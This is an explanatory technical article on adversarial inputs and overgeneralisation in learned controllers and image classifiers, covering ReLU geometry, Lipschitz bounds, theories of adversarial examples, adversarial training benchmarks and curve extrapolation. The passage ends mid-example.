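# Adversarial inputs and overgeneralisation in learned control policies

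## Learned controllers and two ways their networks fail

A learned controller is a program that operates a machine using a rule derived from data instead of one written by an engineer. The rule is usually a neural network, a function whose behaviour depends on thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training sets these numbers. Such controllers make four-legged robots walk, move robot arms and steer cars. They have two well-known weaknesses. A small, deliberately chosen change to the input can alter the output sharply, and an input unlike anything in the training data still produces a definite output, which may be badly wrong. When either weakness causes an error, the machine moves wrongly, whereas a program that labels photographs would give a wrong label.

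### The loop

Control theory and machine learning describe control problems with the same few terms, set out in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026). The state x(t) is the set of variables that describe the machine and its surroundings at time step t. For a walking robot, it includes joint angles, joint speeds and body tilt. The action u(t) is whatever the controller can command, such as a target angle for each joint. The dynamics f is the physics, written as a function that gives the next state from the current state and action.

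A controller rarely has the state itself. It has an observation o(t), the readings of cameras, joint encoders and other sensors, which may be noisy or incomplete. The policy π is the function that turns an observation into an action, and "controller" is another word for it. Together:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)),  u(t) = π(o(t)).

Under open-loop control, a machine follows a fixed sequence of actions whatever happens. Under closed-loop control, each action depends on the latest observation and changes the state that the next observation measures. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that closed-loop control is used because it provides corrective feedback when the world departs from the plan.

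### How a policy gets its parameters

In imitation learning, a person or an existing controller performs the task while a computer records the sensor readings and the action that followed each one. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) explains that this approach is used because nobody can easily engineer the detailed movements for every object and situation a robot arm might meet. Behaviour cloning, the simplest version, treats the recordings as an ordinary fitting problem. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the algorithm looks for the parameters that minimise the average gap between the policy's action and the expert's across the demonstrations.

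Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The engineer writes a reward, a number r(t) that scores each step. An algorithm lets the policy try actions, often in simulation, and adjusts the parameters to raise the expected value of r(0) + γr(1) + γ²r(2) + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes early reward count for more. Vernade and colleagues give the example of a simulated running robot with six joints, which is rewarded for running fast and has no set trajectory to follow.

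Both methods optimise an average over the situations that the demonstrator visited or the simulator generated. The training distribution is the range of those situations and how often each occurs.

Learned controllers use networks with many parameters because their inputs can combine in too many ways to list an action for each. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the inputs of two policies for the same four-legged robot. The simpler policy takes in 48 numbers at every step, and the other takes in 341, of which 208 are heights of the surrounding ground. Even if each number could take only ten values, a table with one action for every combination of inputs would need 10⁴⁸ rows for the simpler policy. A network replaces the table with a formula flexible enough to fit the examples, and running it on the robot takes little computation because the heavy optimisation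 happened beforehand. For combinations that training never covered, the output is whatever the fitted formula gives.

### Straight pieces and steepness

Many of these networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, each of which outputs the larger of zero and its input. A ReLU network stacks layers of these units and passes weighted sums from each layer to the next. Weighted sums are linear, and a ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so the network computes a continuous function made of linear pieces. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) describes these pieces as finitely many regions of the input space, on each of which the output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs.

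For example, a network with two ReLU units can compute ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1), which is zero for negative x, rises with slope 1 until x = 1, and falls with slope −1 for all larger x. At x = 1000 it returns −998, even if no training example lay beyond x = 2.

Any single piece is easy to understand, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs and the size of the network, according to *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026). Stargalla and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can count them exactly, even for a network with one hidden layer, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. An engineer therefore cannot check the pieces one by one, which is part of why it is hard to prove that a network behaves properly on every allowed input.

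How steep the pieces are matters as much as how many there are. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit change of its input. Formally, as in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), it is the smallest γ (unrelated to the discount factor) for which

‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖ ≤ γ‖x₁ − x₂‖

holds for every pair of inputs, where the bars measure length. The two-unit function has a Lipschitz constant of 1. If a policy has Lipschitz constant L, a sensor error no larger than ε can change its action by at most L·ε. Multiplying together the sizes of the layers' weight matrices gives an upper limit on L for a ReLU network, though usually a very generous one.

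Making L too small can increase a controller's error, and the best value depends on the conditions. *Neural-ESO* (2026) reports tests of four values of L for the network inside a tracking controller. In familiar conditions, the mean tracking error was 2.73 cm at L = 0.2, where the network was too constrained to fit the task. The error fell to 0.37 cm at L = 1.0 and rose to 1.43 cm at L = 2.0, where noise disrupted the controller. In unfamiliar conditions, the best setting was L = 0.5, with an error of 0.63 cm, compared with 1.53 cm at L = 1.0. Choosing L therefore meant deciding which conditions mattered more.

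### Close to the data and far from it

An adversarial input is one that somebody chose, within stated limits, to make a network's output wrong. The perturbation limit, usually written ε, is the largest change allowed. When ε is small, the input lies close to data on which the network works well. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) gave an early demonstration in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. They changed the screen of the video game Pong so slightly that storing the picture in the ordinary 8-bit format erases the change, and the policy missed the ball. Researchers still argue over why such small changes can make networks fail.

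An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those in the training data, although the field has no agreed definition of how unlike it must be, as Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) concede in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*. Their example is a delivery drone that has to fly at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. A network can fail on such an input simply because it is far from the training data, without an adversary or a steep function. The two-unit example is no steeper at x = 1000 than at x = 2. The fault is overgeneralisation, which means applying a learned rule, without any sign of doubt, to inputs for which the data gave no support. Sinha and colleagues note that classifiers are often confidently wrong on these inputs. Many control policies output an action with no measure of confidence.

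Unfamiliar inputs do not always make a policy fail, however. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adversarial Policies*, using simulated humanoid robots that compete in pairs. Opponents that moved at random or stayed still were new to the trained policies, but they won less than 1% of games in sumo wrestling and in a contest where one robot tries to block a runner. The researchers then used optimisation to search for an opponent that could beat the same runner, and the one they found won 86% of games without ever standing up. It also drove the runner's network into internal states far from its normal ones, so the two failures can occur together.

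The two failures also need different remedies. A small Lipschitz constant limits how much a small change in the input can change the output, but it doesn't make the output correct in regions without training data. More varied data covers some of those regions, but may not remove the places where the output changes sharply. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 image classifiers and found no statistically significant correlation between resistance to adversarial inputs and performance on unfamiliar kinds of image.

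### Why the average hides both

Engineers usually judge a network by its average error on test examples held back from training. This average weights each input by how often it occurs. Test examples normally come from the same source as the training data, so they leave out inputs far from that data. Adversarial inputs lie close to ordinary examples but are so rare that random sampling seldom puts one in the test set.

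The resulting gap can be very large. In one comparison by Hesse and colleagues, eleven conventionally trained classifiers labelled 82% of ordinary test images correctly. Under attack they kept only 12% of that accuracy, or about one image in ten. On sketches, silhouettes and other unfamiliar styles they kept 60% of it. Across all 326 models in the comparison, the more accurate ones tended to do better on both counts, so accuracy on ordinary images helps to rank models, but it can't be used to predict how much accuracy any of them will lose.

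Rare failures also take many random trials to detect. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that confidence in a failure rate below ε (here a probability, not a perturbation limit) requires at least 1/ε trials. A policy that fails at exactly the rate ε will still get through 1/ε trials without a failure about 37% of the time, and 95% confidence takes roughly 3/ε trials. After a training run of 300,000 trials, their simulated humanoid, which had to stay on its feet, fell about once in every 110,000 random trials. A random test a tenth as long as the training run would most likely have found no falls. When they used a second network to choose difficult starting poses, the median search found a fall within 33 trials.

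### Errors that move the machine

A policy's mistake changes the next state, x(t+1), and with it the next observation and action, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph does not affect which photograph it receives next. The consequences of a policy's mistake therefore depend on how the policy and the system it controls interact in the feedback loop.

Suppose x is a vehicle's distance from its intended path, and the vehicle drifts so that x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t), where u is the controller's correction. A policy that outputs u = −0.7·x gives x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t), so a one-metre deviation caused by a mistake shrinks to about three centimetres in five steps and may go unnoticed. Now suppose that further out, where training data were thin, the fitted policy corrects in the same direction but more weakly, with u = −0.1·x. Then x(t+1) = 1.1·x(t), so the deviation grows almost elevenfold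 in 25 steps and the vehicle never returns to its path.

Controllers without neural networks have this limit too. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a feedback law designed around a planned motion may recover slowly after a large disturbance, settle into an unintended motion, or fail entirely. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* notes that one early mistake makes further mistakes more likely for a policy trained by imitation, because the robot may then face situations that are rare in the demonstrations. A small disturbance near the training data can therefore become an out-of-distribution problem.

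Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the growth can be severe even where one would expect none. They considered systems in which disturbances die out by themselves and the expert's actions vary smoothly with the state. For some such systems, any smooth, deterministic policy learned from recordings alone makes errors in operation that exceed the error achievable on the recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This happens because the recordings fit two different machines, and a policy that imitates the expert well on one will destabilise the other. In their simulation, sending no commands at all eventually gave smaller errors than every learned policy they tried. They also proved that behaviour cloning copes when the demonstrations spread widely enough over the possible states.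 Still, a low error on recorded data is weak evidence of how a policy will perform in operation. Sinha and colleagues argue for this reason that roboticists should assess the whole system in its feedback loop rather than the network's accuracy alone.

### What an attacker knows and what an attacker can change

A claim that somebody "attacked" a policy means little without two further facts, one of which is how much the attacker knew. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box if the attacker has little or none and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box attacks lie between. An attacker who has the policy's weights can calculate which direction of change in each input does the most harm. Few real attackers have the weights, and NIST says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to consider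 the worst case. But keeping the weights secret only partly protects a policy. Huang and colleagues trained substitute policies for the same game, computed adversarial inputs against those, and found that the inputs often worked on the original too, though less well when the attacker knew less. The attack in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) starts from only recordings of the task done safely.

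The other fact is access, meaning what the attacker can change. An attacker who alters sensor values replaces u(t) = π(o(t)) with u(t) = π(o(t) + δ(t)), where each entry of δ stays within ε. The machine's true state still follows the dynamics f, but the policy receives a false input. An attacker may instead change the scene, for example with paint on a road surface that would confuse a car's lane-following policy, as Huang and colleagues suggested. Or the attacker may control another agent, as Gleave and colleagues did. They note that a pedestrian or another driver can affect a car's camera image only through physically possible actions, and cannot make a building disappear. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack through an agent that takes no part in the victim's task.

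An attack through a bystander is harder to carry out than one on raw sensor values, so a successful one is more worrying. The same failures could also happen by chance, without a malicious person, because Shi and colleagues kept their attacks within the range of sensor errors, commands and pushes that a robot might meet in ordinary work.

The ten cases below are image classifiers, fitted curves, controllers learned from recorded data, game players and simulated robots, a walking robot, robot arms, collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, controllers trained together with a stability proof, an aircraft that taxis by camera, and driverless cars. The first cases involve networks that don't control anything, where each failure is easiest to see. Later cases involve machines on which engineers have tried testing, retraining, proof and monitoring.

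## Image classifiers: why tiny input changes flip the answer

An image classifier is a network that takes the brightness values of a picture and gives a score to each of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability is the network's answer. Most of the research below uses two public collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and networks usually take its images at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Brightness runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, and researchers state perturbation limits in these steps.

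In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make leading classifiers fail by optimising an image to maximise the network's error. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), the changes were too small to see, and the networks misclassified the images with high confidence. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks. Durgule's *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports that these included networks with a different architecture or different training data. The failures therefore could not be due only to an accident in one network's training. A year later, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy proposed an explanation that can be followed with little more than arithmetic.

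### Small changes that add up

Consider the simplest possible classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The answer is one class if the score w·x is positive and another if it is negative. Suppose there are 150,528 inputs and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who knows the weights raises each input that has a positive weight by 1/255 and lowers each of the others by the same amount. Every one of these changes pushes the score in the same direction, so the total is

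(1/255) × 150,528 × 0.01 ≈ 5.9.

If the attacker picks the directions at random instead, most of the changes cancel. The typical total then grows with the square root of the number of inputs, which is 388:

(1/255) × 388 × 0.01 ≈ 0.015.

If the score is the logarithm of the odds between the two classes, a shift of 5.9 turns 95% confidence in one into 95% confidence in the other, while a shift of 0.015 has no noticeable effect. This is why a classifier can tolerate random noise and still fail under an attack of the same size.

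The classifier in this example isn't especially steep. Its Lipschitz constant is the length of its weight vector, about 3.9. But the attacker's change has a length of about 1.5, because 150,528 tiny steps add up, and 3.9 × 1.5 gives the same 5.9. A uniformly mid-grey image has a length of 194, so the change is less than 1% as long. Steeper networks are more vulnerable. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that some researchers attribute this vulnerability to large singular values, the factors by which a layer's weight matrix stretches certain directions, since these raise the Lipschitz constant near an input.

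In a ReLU network, the calculation is exact as long as the image stays on one linear piece. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to design an attack, the fast gradient sign method. The method calculates whether raising each input value would increase or decrease the network's error, then moves every value by the full perturbation limit in the direction that increases the error.

Near-linearity is not the whole explanation, because if it were, this single step should do about as well as any other attack. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that attacks which take many small steps and recalculate the direction each time are more effective, so the slopes must change within the perturbation limit. The calculation also takes the weights as given, so it shows how tiny changes can add up but not why training puts so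 much weight on patterns that mean nothing to a person.

### Patterns that people do not use

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues offered an explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Training favours any pattern that helps predict the label, including faint ones that people never notice. Such a pattern can predict the label reliably in ordinary photographs but be so faint that a tiny change to the image reverses it. The paper calls these patterns non-robust features.

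Their theory predicts, surprisingly, that a network can learn to classify ordinary images from a training set whose labels look wrong to a person. They tested this in an experiment that *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) summarises. They altered each training image slightly so that a network misclassified it, then labelled it with the network's wrong answer. For example, a picture of a dog that the network now classified as "cat" was labelled "cat". A new network trained on these images learned to classify unaltered ones, so the alterations must have contained real information about what cats look like to a network. The theory also explains why some attacks work on several networks, since networks trained on similar photographs would pick up the same faint patterns.

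The experiment shows that some adversarial changes consist of useful patterns, but it doesn't rule out others that don't. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that adversarial inputs of this second kind exist and calls them adversarial bugs. It uses this distinction to explain why networks trained on data chosen to exclude the fragile patterns are still less robust than networks trained directly against attacks.

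### Geometry, and networks that have learned nothing

In another group of theories, the cause is the large number of input dimensions. Take points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, and let a classifier divide the sphere at its equator. A random point typically lies about 1/√d from the equator, and about 95% of points lie within 2/√d of it. When d is 150,528, 2/√d is about 0.005, so moving a point by about half a percent of the radius is enough to change the class of nearly every point. The isoperimetric inequality, a classical theorem, implies that no other way of cutting the sphere in half keeps points further from the boundary. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) notes that similar results hold for balls and cubes, and for any division into a few sizeable classes.

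*The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) found that the images of each class cluster too tightly for the proofs to apply. If photographs filled image space evenly, the proofs would make every classifier vulnerable, including human vision. Adversarial inputs still appeared, and they became easier to make as resolution increased. In one set of images, the average squared change needed to cause an error fell about fifteenfold as the image size rose from 64 to 400 pixels. At the smallest size, forcing a particular wrong answer took 3.8 times as much squared change as causing any error, but at the largest it took 2.25 times as much. The study does not establish whether the cause is geometry, the structure of real images or some property of neural networks.

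Mathematicians have got further with networks whose weights are still random, before any training. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, studied convolutional networks, the type that applies the same small filter across the whole image. They proved that, with probability at least 95%, one step along the gradient changes the answer for a given input. The argument has three parts:

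- The output of a random network is probably small, at most some constant a in size.
- The slope at the input is probably at least some constant C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C, the slope probably changes by no more than C/3.

Following the slope downhill over that distance therefore lowers the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so a positive output becomes negative. For typical images, the required change is of the order of the image's length divided by the square root of the number of inputs. For the mid-grey ImageNet picture, that is about a third of one brightness step per input, times a constant that the proof does not specify.

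The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, widths that don't grow too much from layer to layer, and smooth units, which excludes ReLUs. Daniely's earlier proof covers ReLUs and networks of any width, but it shows only that adversarial inputs exist, not how to find them.

These results count against any theory that relies entirely on learned patterns, because an untrained network has learned none. They also support a version of the linear explanation, since the proofs work by showing that the slope barely changes. But a trained network has very different weights, and the proofs don't establish that its fragility comes from its random initial weights.

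### Features that share the same units

A more recent theory concerns how networks store learned features, such as fur or wheels. Researchers who study the insides of networks often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can represent many more features if their directions overlap slightly. This overlap, called superposition, usually does little harm because few features are present in any one image.

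An attacker can exploit the overlap by slightly activating many unrelated features. If feature i is pushed by δᵢ and overlaps with the target feature by εᵢ, the target receives the sum of the products δᵢεᵢ. Each product is negligible, but the attacker can give them all the same sign so that they add up. This is the same linear calculation as before, with features in place of pixels. It would also explain why adversarial changes look like noise, since the features have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

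Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial inputs, using toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then try to reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by varying how often each feature appeared in the data. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where pairs of features pointed in opposite directions. Training the networks against attacks also reduced superposition, so causation ran in both directions.

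The evidence from real networks is weaker. Nobody has a direct way to measure superposition in ResNet18, a standard ImageNet classifier, so Gorton and Lewis trained a second network to break its internal signals down into separate features. This worked better on more robust versions of the classifier, which suggests that those versions had less superposition. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot change superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness changes too. Even their robust toy networks often resisted attacks better than the amount of superposition would predict.

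### How much of image space a class fills

Salvatore and colleagues asked which of all possible images a network confidently classifies as a cat. They define a class's perceptual manifold as the set of all inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample from this set, they start with an image of random noise and repeatedly change it slightly in the direction that most increases the class's probability, clipping brightness values to the range from 0 to 1 after each change. They stop once the probability passes 0.9.

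They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy. Their main measure is the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the amounts by which the samples vary along each principal direction, it is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The first measure is exactly k when the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others. A second measure uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours and gives only a lower bound when there are many dimensions.

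The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a conventional CIFAR-10 classifier with 94.78% accuracy, and about 10 for real photographs of a single class. The neighbour-based estimates were at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, the figure was more than 130,000 out of 150,528 for a standard network and about 20 for photographs. There was a similar gap in CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions, and the result was the same when the description was a string of random letters. The samples themselves look like noise.

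Salvatore and colleagues argue that this is where adversarial inputs come from. If the cat region extends in nearly every direction, then every picture of a dog is close to it. They illustrate the point with a region shaped like a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to this region is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

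where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius. The first term shrinks as d grows because there are fewer directions in which the point can miss the region. With D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a region of few dimensions to about 50 for one with all 3,072. Two random points are about 512 apart on the same scale.

The theory predicts that the regions of more robust networks have fewer dimensions and lie further from a random image. The researchers checked this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks using robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still labels correctly under attack. They took these figures from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with a set of four attacks called AutoAttack. Both predictions held, and they saw the same pattern on ImageNet. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, compared with 10 for real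 photographs. The samples started to look like the animals only where the ratio was lowest, between about 80 and 140 for the deer, dog and horse classes of one robust network.

The correlation is clear, but "dimension" is used loosely here. Strictly, the region has all 3,072 dimensions for any network with continuous outputs, robust or not, because any small enough step from a confident input leads to another confident input. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread, and random noise already spreads evenly over all 3,072 dimensions. If a slight adjustment to the noise makes the network confident, the finished samples will be spread almost as evenly as the noise was, whatever the region's shape. The two tests therefore overlap, since both partly measure how little the noise has to change. They are good evidence that a fragile network's confident regions lie close to almost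 everything, including photographs, from which the researchers measured slightly shorter distances. They are weaker evidence about the shape of those regions, and they don't explain why training produces them.

### Whether large networks are to blame

A network's capacity is the range of functions it can represent, which grows with its number of parameters. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) that, under broad assumptions, a network needs many more parameters to fit noisy training data smoothly than to fit it at all. Sharp swings between training examples may therefore come from too little capacity rather than too much.

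Suppose a network with p parameters learns from n examples with d inputs each, and that the labels contain some noise. Suppose also that the network fits the examples so closely that it has fitted some of the noise. Then, under certain conditions on the data and the size of the parameters, and with inputs scaled to a length of about 1, its Lipschitz constant is at least roughly

√(nd/p),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. About n parameters are enough to fit n examples, but a network of that size must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about √d. To fit the same examples smoothly it needs about nd parameters, or d times as many. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, nd is about 150 million. The number that matters in practice may be much smaller, because real images vary in far fewer directions than they have inputs.

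The bound limits how smooth a small network can be, but it doesn't guarantee that a large network will be smooth. A large network can represent both steep and gentle functions, and ordinary training does little to favour the gentle ones once the labels are right. The conventional WideResNet-28-10 classifier that Salvatore and colleagues sampled has a robust accuracy of 0%. A network with the same architecture but different training ranks ninth on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), so capacity can't explain the difference between them.

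Capacity does help once the training aims at robustness. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million computer-generated images. They found that the loss, a measure of error that includes errors under attack, follows the formula

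A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is now the number of training images, and the other letters are constants for images of a given quality. A larger network shrinks only the first term. With good images, the most efficient use of computing power was to increase N and D at roughly the same rate.

### Training against attacks

The training that makes the difference is adversarial training. Aleksander Madry and colleagues put it in its standard form in 2017, as a contest between the choice of parameters θ and the choice of a perturbation δ:

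minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here L is the error on an image x with the correct label y, and no entry of δ may exceed the perturbation limit. The inner maximum is the largest error an attacker can cause on each image with the current network. The outer minimisation adjusts the network to reduce that error. Researchers have applied the same idea to policies, perturbing sensor readings instead of photographs.

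Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the training algorithm approximates it by projected gradient descent. In the version that Bartoldson and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the limit is 8/255, and the algorithm starts from a random change within that limit. It then moves every input value by 2/255 in the direction that increases the error and cuts back any change that exceeds the limit. It repeats these two steps ten times before each update of the network, so an update takes about nine times as much computation as in ordinary training. Because the search is approximate, there is no proof that the finished network will withstand a better attack.

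All the theories can explain why this works, since it could flatten the slopes, discourage fragile patterns, reduce superposition or shrink the confident regions. Its success is therefore only weak evidence for any one theory over the others.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 RobustBench networks with conventionally trained ones. The table gives the leaderboard records as of July 2026. Its last column shows how much ordinary accuracy robust networks lose on average compared with conventionally trained networks of identical architecture. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

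| Images | Perturbation limit | Record accuracy under attack | Ordinary accuracy of the record holder | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 8.5 points |

The loss in accuracy looks larger when compared with the best ordinary classifiers, which reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, but some of that gap comes from differences in architecture and training data. The same-architecture figure for ImageNet may understate the loss, because Bunzel used scores from ordinary networks trained with an older recipe.

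The leaderboard has no entries newer than 2024, and all three records belong to a method from that year. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) take an adversarially trained network and replace any internal signal close to its average value with that average. They reason that fragile patterns survive adversarial training as small variations, which this step removes. The method raised the CIFAR-10 record from 73.71% to 75.28%. But it makes the network's response flat in places, which can leave a gradient-based attack without a slope to follow. AutoAttack includes one attack that uses no gradients, partly to catch such cases. Even so, Salvatore and colleagues note that robust accuracy measured by attacks is an upper limit, because a stronger attack could lower it.

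Bartoldson and colleagues doubt that larger networks and more data will close the remaining gap. Their best network, trained on 300 million generated images, reached 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Their formula predicts that this accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. In a small study, people shown the attacked images agreed with the original labels only about 90% of the time, because the attack had changed the other images so much that their labels no longer fitted. A perfect score is therefore the wrong target for this test. The record is about 25 points below a perfect score but only about 15 points below human performance.

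Attacks on robust networks can thus fool people too, but these networks still classify some images differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared four robust ImageNet classifiers with people. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which led two of the classifiers to prefer different answers, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each classifier matched the people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The design makes the average close to half, because the two classifiers disagree on every picture and so exactly one of them matches whatever a person chooses. Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with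 each other 81.3% of the time. If adversarial training simply removed the patterns that people don't use, the networks' agreement with people should have been closer to 81.3%.

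## Fitted curves: what networks do beyond their training data

Overgeneralisation is easiest to see in a network with one input and one output, because a single graph shows its whole function as a curve. Fitting a curve to example points is called regression. Behaviour cloning is also regression, so a cloned policy can fail outside its training data in the same ways as a fitted curve.

### Why the curve runs straight on

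In a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer, each unit can bend the curve at one input value, called a breakpoint. Training moves the breakpoints to reduce the error on the examples, and there is no error to reduce outside them. Past the outermost breakpoint on either side, the output follows a straight line.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that networks with many inputs also quickly become nearly linear along a fixed direction from the origin. As the input t·v moves outward in the direction v, the difference between the network's slope along v and a constant shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The proof assumes an infinitely wide two-layer network trained in infinitesimally small steps. In tests on ordinary networks, straight lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the predictions outside the training range.

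Outside its training data, a ReLU network becomes nearly straight along lines from the origin, so it can extrapolate correctly only if the true function is also close to straight along those lines. The networks that Xu and colleagues trained failed to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots, and succeeded on linear functions only when the training examples surrounded the origin in all directions. If one input never varied in training, or was always positive, the errors outside the training data were much larger.

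### Confidence that grows with distance

The same straight lines make classifiers overconfident. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that, for almost any input x, confidence tends to 100% as every number in x is multiplied by a growing factor α. Once αx has reached an outermost piece, the score of each class is a constant plus α times a fixed number, so the gap between the top two scores grows in proportion to α. The standard formula for turning scores into probabilities depends on these gaps. With two classes and a gap of 0.5α, the confidence is 62% at α = 1 and 99.3% at α = 10, although the input has come no closer to any example of the class.

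Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, only means that α has to be larger to reach the same confidence. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, since these inputs have high confidence. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because brightness cannot exceed 1. A robot's joint speeds and contact forces have looser limits, and a fall or collision can take them well beyond anything in the training data.

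### Fitting x squared

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, tested how a network fits the curve x² inside and outside its training range of −3 to 3. They trained a network of twelve ReLU units on 5 evenly spaced points, then on 10, 25 and 150. The error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052. The number of breakpoints in use rose only from 10 to 12, so most of the improvement came from placing them better.

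Straight pieces can't match a curve exactly. If a piece of width h meets the curve at both ends, the gap between them is at most

h² · max|f″| / 8,

where f″ is the curve's second derivative, a measure of how sharply it bends. Halving the width of the pieces cuts this limit to a quarter. With one input, that takes twice as many pieces. With the 48 inputs of the simpler walking policy described earlier, it could take up to 2⁴⁸ times as many, or about 280 trillion.

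More examples between −3 and 3 do much less to improve a ReLU network's fit to x² outside that range. At best, the network learns the slope of x² at 3, which is 6, from the edge of the data. Beyond 3 it then continues along the line 6x − 9, so its error is x² − (6x − 9) = (x − 3)². At x = 6 it outputs 27 instead of 36, however many examples it was trained on.

Networks with other kinds of unit fail differently. Sigmoid units level off at both ends, and the sigmoid network's output flattened at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU units, which are common in large language models, are smooth relatives of the ReLU. Each is nearly flat on one side, but a network that fits x² normally contains units facing both ways, so the GELU network's output grew on both sides. At x = 200 and x = −200 it was between 1,100 and 1,200, while the true value is 40,000. Between −6 and 6, the GELU network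 followed the parabola more closely than the other two.

Rocha and colleagues also report that a ReLU network recovers |x|, which consists of two straight pieces, and extrapolates it with essentially no error. The failures on x² therefore come from fitting a curve with straight pieces.

### A controller that works up to a point

For a machine, the size of the error matters less than its effect on the motion. Take a machine with one state variable x that changes at the rate

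dx/dt = x³ + u,

where u is the controller's action. Without control, x runs away from zero, and the further it gets the faster it goes. An expert applies u = −2x³, which gives dx/dt = −x³, so the state returns towards zero from any start.

Suppose a ReLU network has learned from recordings of the expert between x = −2 and x = 2. It matches the expert at every multiple of 0.5 and is linear between those points. By the formula above, its error is at most 0.5² × 24 / 8 = 0.75. The largest actual error is 0.66, near x = 1.76, where the expert's action is −10.8. The average error over the range is 0.25. These errors help, because the network pushes slightly harder towards zero than the expert does between the matching points.

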